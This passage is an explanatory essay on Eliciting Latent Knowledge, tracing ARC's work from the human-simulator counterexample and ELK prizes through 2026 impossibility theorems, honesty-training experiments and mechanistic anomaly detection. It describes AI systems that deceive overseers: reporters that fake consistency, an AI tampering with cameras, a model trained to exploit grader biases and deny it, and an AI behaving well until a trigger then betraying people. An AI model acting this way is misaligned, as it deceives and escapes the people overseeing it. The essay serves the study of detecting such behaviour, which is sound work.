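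The trainers could also compare answers across cases. If two thefts are nearly identical but the fake screen tears in only one, the human simulator reports tampering only in that one, which looks suspicious when someone compares the answers. To avoid this, a dishonest reporter might have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible cases, and answering honestly could be less work. The counterexample is a reporter that aims to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would establish the truth. It could also take little computation, since the amount needed may depend on the human model and not on the size of the predictor. They admit that the argument is "very far from watertight".

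### What ARC took from Arbital

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in a short post, *ARC's first technical report*, which links to Yudkowsky's page and calls the two problems closely related. The report itself cites the page in a footnote next to de Blanc's paper. An appendix says that readers who think ELK is important should give "significant epistemic credit" to the MIRI researchers who worked on the problem long before.

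That acknowledges priority, but it doesn't show that ELK grew out of the Arbital page. By Christiano and colleagues' account, Christiano began by worrying that gradient descent might produce a capable agent with its own goals. He hoped to use imitative generalization to learn what such an agent knows without building the agent, and ontology identification turned out to be the most obvious obstacle. He did know the Arbital page, since he had commented on it. In the appendix, Christiano and colleagues trace the human simulator to a different piece by Yudkowsky, "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger", which they say discusses essentially the same counterexample. They also apply the counterexample to de Blanc's method. If someone tampers with the sensors so that state X looks to people like state Y, translating X as Y best satisfies his criterion.

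ARC changed the problem in two main ways. First, Yudkowsky's programmers had to write a utility function that could find diamond in a model they had never seen. ARC's trainers don't have to define diamond, but they do need a training method that reliably produces the translator. Second, ARC limits the questions to plain facts with unambiguous answers, such as whether a thief has quickly swapped the diamond for a fake. It sets aside borderline cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years, and puzzles like carbon-14 and the chimpanzee. This narrower problem is close to the part that Yudkowsky had wanted to separate from moral questions, and ARC considered calling its report "narrow ontology identification".

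*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers a model trained by gradient descent, whereas Yudkowsky considered an agent that keeps revising its own ontology. It calls this mostly a difference in framing, but MIRI's Soares seems to have thought the difference mattered a great deal. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), he argued that an AI's abilities might suddenly improve through something other than gradient descent, as human abilities did through culture. Trainers might then have no easy way to correct the AI, and its new concepts might become unreadable to the reporter. He compared this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution, getting good at decoding the visual cortex, and then meeting a species that does topology. He thought Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, the programme behind natural latents, attacked the central problem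 because it aimed to identify concepts in a way that survives changes in the AI's ontology.

Soares presented the case for ELK through an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting it. Christiano replied that ARC wanted to keep the reporter up to date at each step of training, and he asked for a concrete example of the thinking that would defeat this approach. He found Soares's description too vague to work on, which is a fair complaint about research strategy. But Yudkowsky had asked for a goal that still works after every change of ontology, and updating the reporter during training covers only the changes that gradient descent makes.

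### Forecasts and prizes

Although every proposal in the report fails in some case, its authors were fairly optimistic. They no longer thought it was clear that the problem had a fundamental difficulty rather than many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of enough progress within a year to change the overall picture at 25%. The report notes that its authors disagreed about these numbers. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK, since a predictor might contain learning processes of its own.

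The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then ran a contest, announced in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample described so far. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker needed a new counterexample to defeat it. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total, according to its *ELK prize results*. No prize exceeded $20,000. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. The results may be better evidence of how naturally people arrive at the same ideas than of whether the problem has a solution.

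### Flint's argument

Alex Flint, an independent researcher, suspected that a fully automatic solution was impossible. In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, Flint (2022) imagined an algorithm that takes a predictor and correct labels for a set of easy cases, and produces a reporter. The reporter is guaranteed never to output "yes" when the true answer is "no", and to correctly output "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

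Since every new "yes" is certain to be correct, the trainers can add those cases to the labelled set and run the algorithm again. If they can always find a suitable predictor for the larger set, they can repeat this until the set covers every case. A few labels about diamonds in ordinary rooms would then determine what counts as a diamond in situations nobody has imagined. Flint found this absurd, because people extend their concepts to new situations partly according to what they value, and the labels contained no information about values.

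In one of his examples, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its molecules are now incompatible with all the food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be fine. Flint argued that a reporter would need information about why people care about dogs and diamonds to identify which of these changes stretches a concept beyond the cases where it applies.

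Commenters found several gaps:

- Endless improvement need not lead anywhere. For a reporter that decides whether essays are about astrology, each round could teach it to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would handle new cases forever and learn nothing about astrology. Flint agreed that he might need a stronger guarantee, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases.
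- Repetition cannot create information that the first labels lacked. Flint agreed with this too, but said it left open how much information they contained.
- Two possible worlds could agree on every easy case and disagree about a hard one, so a reporter that must never wrongly say "yes" could not say "yes" there. Flint objected that this would also rule out ordinary machine learning.

The last point seems stronger than Flint allowed. A program that tells cats from dogs works well in practice, but nobody guarantees that it will never make a mistake, and his algorithm must provide that guarantee.

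Other commenters pointed out that ARC had excluded ambiguous cases, so a reporter could decline to answer them. Flint replied that knowing when to decline also requires knowing what people value. The dog example shows that someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules could think "Is the dog healthy?" was a straightforward question. But "Will the dog be able to eat?" is also straightforward, and an honest answer to it would have exposed the plan. Flint acknowledged that he had not proved a formal impossibility result.

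### The 2026 impossibility theorems

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved a formal result of a different kind. They describe the world as a causal graph that includes the agent's answers and the reward for them. An agent is *robustly capable* if it chooses the best available policy, as measured by its reward, under every change in conditions being considered. Its answer *y* to a question about a variable Y is *honest* if its own model considers no other value more probable:

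P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the agent observes), for every other value y′

An evaluator gives the agent 1 point if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*, a generalisation of ARC's human simulator.

Theorem 5.1 states that if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern the agent can learn, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an engineer judges 1,000 pieces of code and misjudges 20 of them in a predictable way. An honest agent that always recognises correct code scores 980, and one that copies the engineer's judgments scores 1,000. The theorem uses a strict definition of capability, so an agent that scores 980 doesn't count as robustly capable. It doesn't show that training would fail to produce an honest agent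 that scores slightly below the maximum.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some under other conditions, for instance on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the training method does not favor some agents that are robustly capable in training over others, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof is a precise version of the SmartVault table. Honest answers and the evaluator's guesses earn the same reward throughout training, so the reward cannot rule out the simulator.

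The paper's title overstates this result. Theorem 5.2 shows only that such a method *may* produce a simulator, and gives no probability. It also covers only methods with no preference between agents that do equally well, and ARC designed its penalties on size, time and inconsistency to create such a preference. Gradient descent probably also favours some agents over others, although nobody knows whether it favours honest ones. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback with tools that examine a model's internals.

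Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that every question is about one of those variables, in a language the agent and its developers share. These assumptions rule out ontology mismatch. If the agent's model has no variable for "diamond", the probabilities in the definition of honesty don't exist, so no answer about diamonds counts as honest or dishonest under that definition. They ask what an honest answer would mean in that case and leave the question to future work.

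The theorems therefore show that a human simulator can arise even when the AI has every concept its questioners use. A training method that prevented this would still need a way to connect "diamond" to a model that has no variable for it, which is what Yudkowsky asked for in 2015.

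## Experiments on language models and ARC's turn to mechanistic explanations

Researchers can already test ways to get a language model to report facts it has the concepts for, which is the part of the problem that doesn't involve ontology mismatch. In 2024 Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose studied "quirky" models, which they had trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. They found that linear probes, classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, could recover the right answer even when the model's output was wrong. Two studies from 2026 try to get the model itself to answer differently.

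### A second personality

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) used an open-source copy of a model that Anthropic had designed to test auditors. The copy is a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B trained to exploit invented biases in its grading, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and then trained to deny doing so.

Dietz and colleagues add a small set of weights, called a LoRA adapter, to a language model. The adapter stays off while the model answers. They then switch it on and tell the model to review its answer honestly. The model now acts as a second personality and writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

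If someone who saw only the answers could write the training reviews, the adapter could learn to imitate that person, much like ARC's human simulator. The researchers therefore gave their reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, information beyond the answers. It wrote each task with two prompts, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour, and it knew which prompt had produced each answer. None of the training examples contained the invented biases.

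| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased model, adapter off | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Biased model, adapter on | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The abstract's 96% is an average over both kinds of answer, but the baseline of nearly 0% it is compared with covers only the biased ones. The more useful baseline is 72.2%, from an ordinary Llama that had never learned the biases. It flagged almost half of the biased answers, so these were easier for outsiders to spot than Dietz and colleagues say. The improvement is still large, and the written reviews are hard to explain as guesswork. In one, the model wrote that it had included a fact because "my reward model favors responses that mention country populations".

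It is less clear that the adapter reads what the model represented internally when it answered. In the version that scored 96%, the adapter also changed how the model reread its answer. When the researchers kept the adapter off during the rereading, so that the reviewer worked from the original internal states, the average score fell to between 84.8% and 87.3%. They trained each version only once. The method also did very badly at detecting made-up statistics unless the training covered them, perhaps because a model can invent a number without representing it as false.

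The experiment did not test ontology mismatch, because people had invented the hidden facts and taught them to the model, and the model could state them in plain English.

### Describing the evaluator

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the evaluator behind it, including the evaluator's flaws. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data, and hope that the model can predict what such an evaluator would want.

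In one experiment they trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers to political questions, each labeled with its progressive or conservative slant. They then tested the model with the label "UNBIASED", which it had not seen in training. It scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered a bit less than half of the loss.

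In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Agreeing with it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the evaluator was, and a label described that suggestibility. When the label described an evaluator who could not be flattered at all, the model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% without labels. Those figures are averages over nine runs, and in three of them the labels did not overcome the original model's tendency to agree. Honesty also already earned more points during training whenever agreement earned less than 1 point, so the model only had to extend a habit it had learned in training.

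Ordinary human concepts were again enough to state every fact. An experiment on ontology mismatch would be awkward to design, because experimenters can grade an answer only if they can state the fact themselves. They could perhaps give the questioner fewer concepts than they themselves have, as Yudkowsky did in his example of programmers who knew only about atoms, but neither study did this.

### From translating to explaining

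ARC had meanwhile stopped looking for a reporter. In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor recalls thinking that ELK made sense philosophically but finding it hard to translate into experiments on current models. ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returned to the example of the diamond in the vault and recast the problem as anomaly detection.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes the plan in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). Researchers start with many cases in which nobody could have tampered with the cameras and find an explanation for why the cameras show a diamond. In each new case, a program checks whether the model's activations fit that explanation. If the cameras will show a diamond because the AI has tampered with them, the activations don't fit and the program raises an alarm. This would avoid the hardest part of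 ontology identification, because nobody has to find a variable for "diamond" inside the model.

ARC called the explanations it needed *heuristic explanations*. They resemble the informal arguments that lead mathematicians to believe things they cannot prove. For example, if primes are spread out roughly at random with a known density, there should be infinitely many pairs that differ by two. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues proposed formalising such arguments by treating quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection. An explanation of a neural network might be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, so an algorithm would have to use it.

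ARC first tried related methods on language models, to estimate the probability of rare outputs. According to *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, these methods beat plain random sampling but not importance sampling, a standard technique that draws more of the rare cases and corrects for doing so. ARC then moved to simpler networks and adopted a more precise goal.

### The Matching Sampling Principle

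Eric Neyman of ARC explains the goal in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose a developer wants to know how often a model will do something catastrophic. If this requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability is 10⁻¹⁸. The developer would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate this by only running the model on random inputs, but if they knew about the three events, they could estimate each one separately, with about three million runs in total.

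The *Matching Sampling Principle* is ARC's conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling. Let M be a network with weights θ, which takes a random input *x* and a context *c* that sets the question. With 1/ε² random inputs, sampling has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. The conjecture is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π not much longer than the weights, such that

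average over *c* of [G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − average over *x* of M(*c*, *x*)]² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of the variance of M(*c*, *x*)

G may run for about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network take. Without the context, there would be only one question, and π could simply contain the answer. In the version that matters for safety, a program builds π while the network trains, using a comparable amount of computation. Neyman considers doubling the computation for training a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe.

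G must also be *mechanistic*, a term ARC cannot yet define exactly. Michael Winer, another ARC researcher, gives the working rule in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026): never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

In Winer's example, each number up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose somebody checks 10,000 random numbers and the scores add up to 100.

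Sampling gives an estimate of 100 divided by 10,000, or 0.01, which assumes that the other billion numbers are similar. The mechanistic estimator assumes that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score can't be predicted from another's, so it counts every unchecked number as 0 and divides 100 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.0000001. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically within about 0.00003 of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is hundreds of times closer to it.

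When Winer wrote, mathematicians had proved that the two scores are equally common. He noted that the lack of correlation would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, then unproved. A proof of the hypothesis, found with the help of AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis implies that the scores of the first N numbers add up to little more than √N, much as coin tosses would, which is enough to justify the estimate. It doesn't imply that individual scores are independent, which is closer to a separate conjecture of Chowla's. ARC's method never depended on a proof. Winer claims that if the presumption had been false, there would have been an argument against it that one could add to the estimator.

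The method then depends on finding that argument. Neyman imagines a network that outputs 1 on all hundred inputs checked, while the only explanation available suggests an average of 0. A sampler would estimate 1, but the mechanistic estimator has to assume 0 for all the unchecked inputs and may be wildly wrong.

### Carrying statistics through a network

ARC's main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and then applies a simple function to each result. The network's inputs follow a bell curve, and the task is to estimate its average output.

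The estimator starts with statistics of the inputs called *cumulants* and works out how each layer changes them, without running any input through the network. The lowest-order cumulants are means, variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution is from a bell curve.

Suppose a tiny network has two independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. One neuron computes 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and the other computes 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂. Each has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and their covariance is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The network then applies ReLU, a common function that replaces negative values with zero. If the neurons' values follow a bell curve before this step, each neuron has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341 after it. If the output is the first neuron minus half of the second, its mean is 0.5 × 0.399, about 0.20, and its variance is 1.25 × 0.341, about 0.43.

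After ReLU, the values no longer follow a bell curve, so for a deeper network the algorithm needs the higher cumulants too. It can compute exactly how multiplying by the weights changes the cumulants, but it has to approximate the effect of the ReLU that follows. Wu and colleagues replace ReLU with a sum of polynomials that fits it well when the inputs follow a bell curve, and leave out the small terms. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n, so its higher powers soon become negligible. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink like this, and the algorithm handles it separately.

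For a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error ε, Wu and colleagues prove that the estimator takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. In experiments on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the estimator beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

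This is solid evidence that a mechanistic estimate can beat sampling on a neural network. But a random network hasn't learned anything, so it has no knowledge to elicit.

### Networks that have learned something

*AlgZoo* (2026) describes a collection of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that ARC released in January 2026. ARC judges an explanation of a network by whether it leads to a good mechanistic estimate of the network's performance. The largest network ARC's researchers thought they more or less understood had 32 parameters.

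ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. It worked out roughly what 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons do. For example, one keeps track of the largest number seen up to two steps earlier. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and ARC could not use its partial understanding to adequately estimate the network's accuracy, which anyone can measure by running it on random lists.

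ARC wants to detect structure as training adds it and convert it into advice for the estimator, but Winer says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and Winer cannot explain how it would work. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align an AI to. ARC has recently spent very little time on how to reward an AI only for making the world good, and not for making the user think it is good.

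It may also be infeasible to understand a network by examining it only after training. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by following the network throughout training. This resembles Christiano's answer to Soares, that ARC would update the reporter at every training step.

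### Criticism and replies

Matolcsi doubts that anomaly detection can distinguish tampering from harmless novelty. In his example, a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond, and the AI shoots them down with its own nanobots. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. A detector that defines "the usual reason" narrowly would raise an alarm, but one that defines it broadly might miss an AI that behaved well in training only to gain power and later betrays people for the same reason.

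ARC's proposed answer was that tampering is fragile. If an AI fakes two cameras, deleting half of its actions leaves one camera showing a diamond and the other not. Deleting half of an honest AI's actions might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi points out that this fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras, because an honest AI left defending only one of them would produce the same disagreement. ARC had no solution to this problem.

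The experimental evidence on simpler detectors is mixed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors to flag cases whose internal features differ from those in a trusted set. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. These detectors did not use the explanations ARC wants, so the result is only weak evidence about whether ARC's version could work.

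In *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), Matolcsi discusses rare catastrophes. Suppose an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a public 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The correct factors would be astronomically unlikely to appear in any set of test inputs, so even a perfect estimate of the probability that the AI misbehaves would be too small to train against. One could try to extract the AI's belief about when it will see the factors, but Matolcsi notes that this is more or less ELK again.

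He also objects that some probabilities depend on the world outside the model. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, all three occur together in about 8 of every trillion prompts. But if a tenth of the unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the rate is 1 in 50,000, which is 2.5 million times higher.

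In reply, Winer proposes to learn about the inputs by sampling and to analyse only the network mechanistically. He argues that training may have shaped the network to fool people, but nothing has shaped nature to do so. This makes the problem much cleaner, though the distinction is becoming harder to maintain because optimised systems now produce many of the inputs too. Users paste in text from other models, and AI agents read each other's output.

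### Christiano's bet

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says that ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour by gradient descent.

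Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. (His 50% estimate in 2021 was for the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists.) Success would mean finding explanations automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for instance from 20% to 19.6%.

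A commenter asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that it would yield a lower probability of winning in games where the model wasn't trying to play well, but would never yield the statement "the model is not trying to play chess well". Similarly, people could ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, without having to find the AI's concept of a takeover or even know whether it has one.

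This approach gets around ontology mismatch by asking only about things people could observe. Christiano concedes that it could miss a takeover so well hidden that an investigation would find nothing. He suggests asking what a big investigation would find if it took place at the most damning moment, with all the AI shut down, but calls even this "far from bulletproof". He says ARC will at some point need to work out how to refer to the causes of observations and not just the observations. Yudkowsky's Arbital page had sketched the same idea for diamonds, with a goal that refers to whatever caused the pictures.

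Christiano says ARC cannot yet explain "even the simplest networks" and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. One commenter claimed to have an exact account of the 432-parameter network but kept the code private. In mid-November 2026, the newest entry on ARC's blog was still Winer's post from June. By then ARC had launched a public contest to improve its estimator for random networks. Christiano thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.
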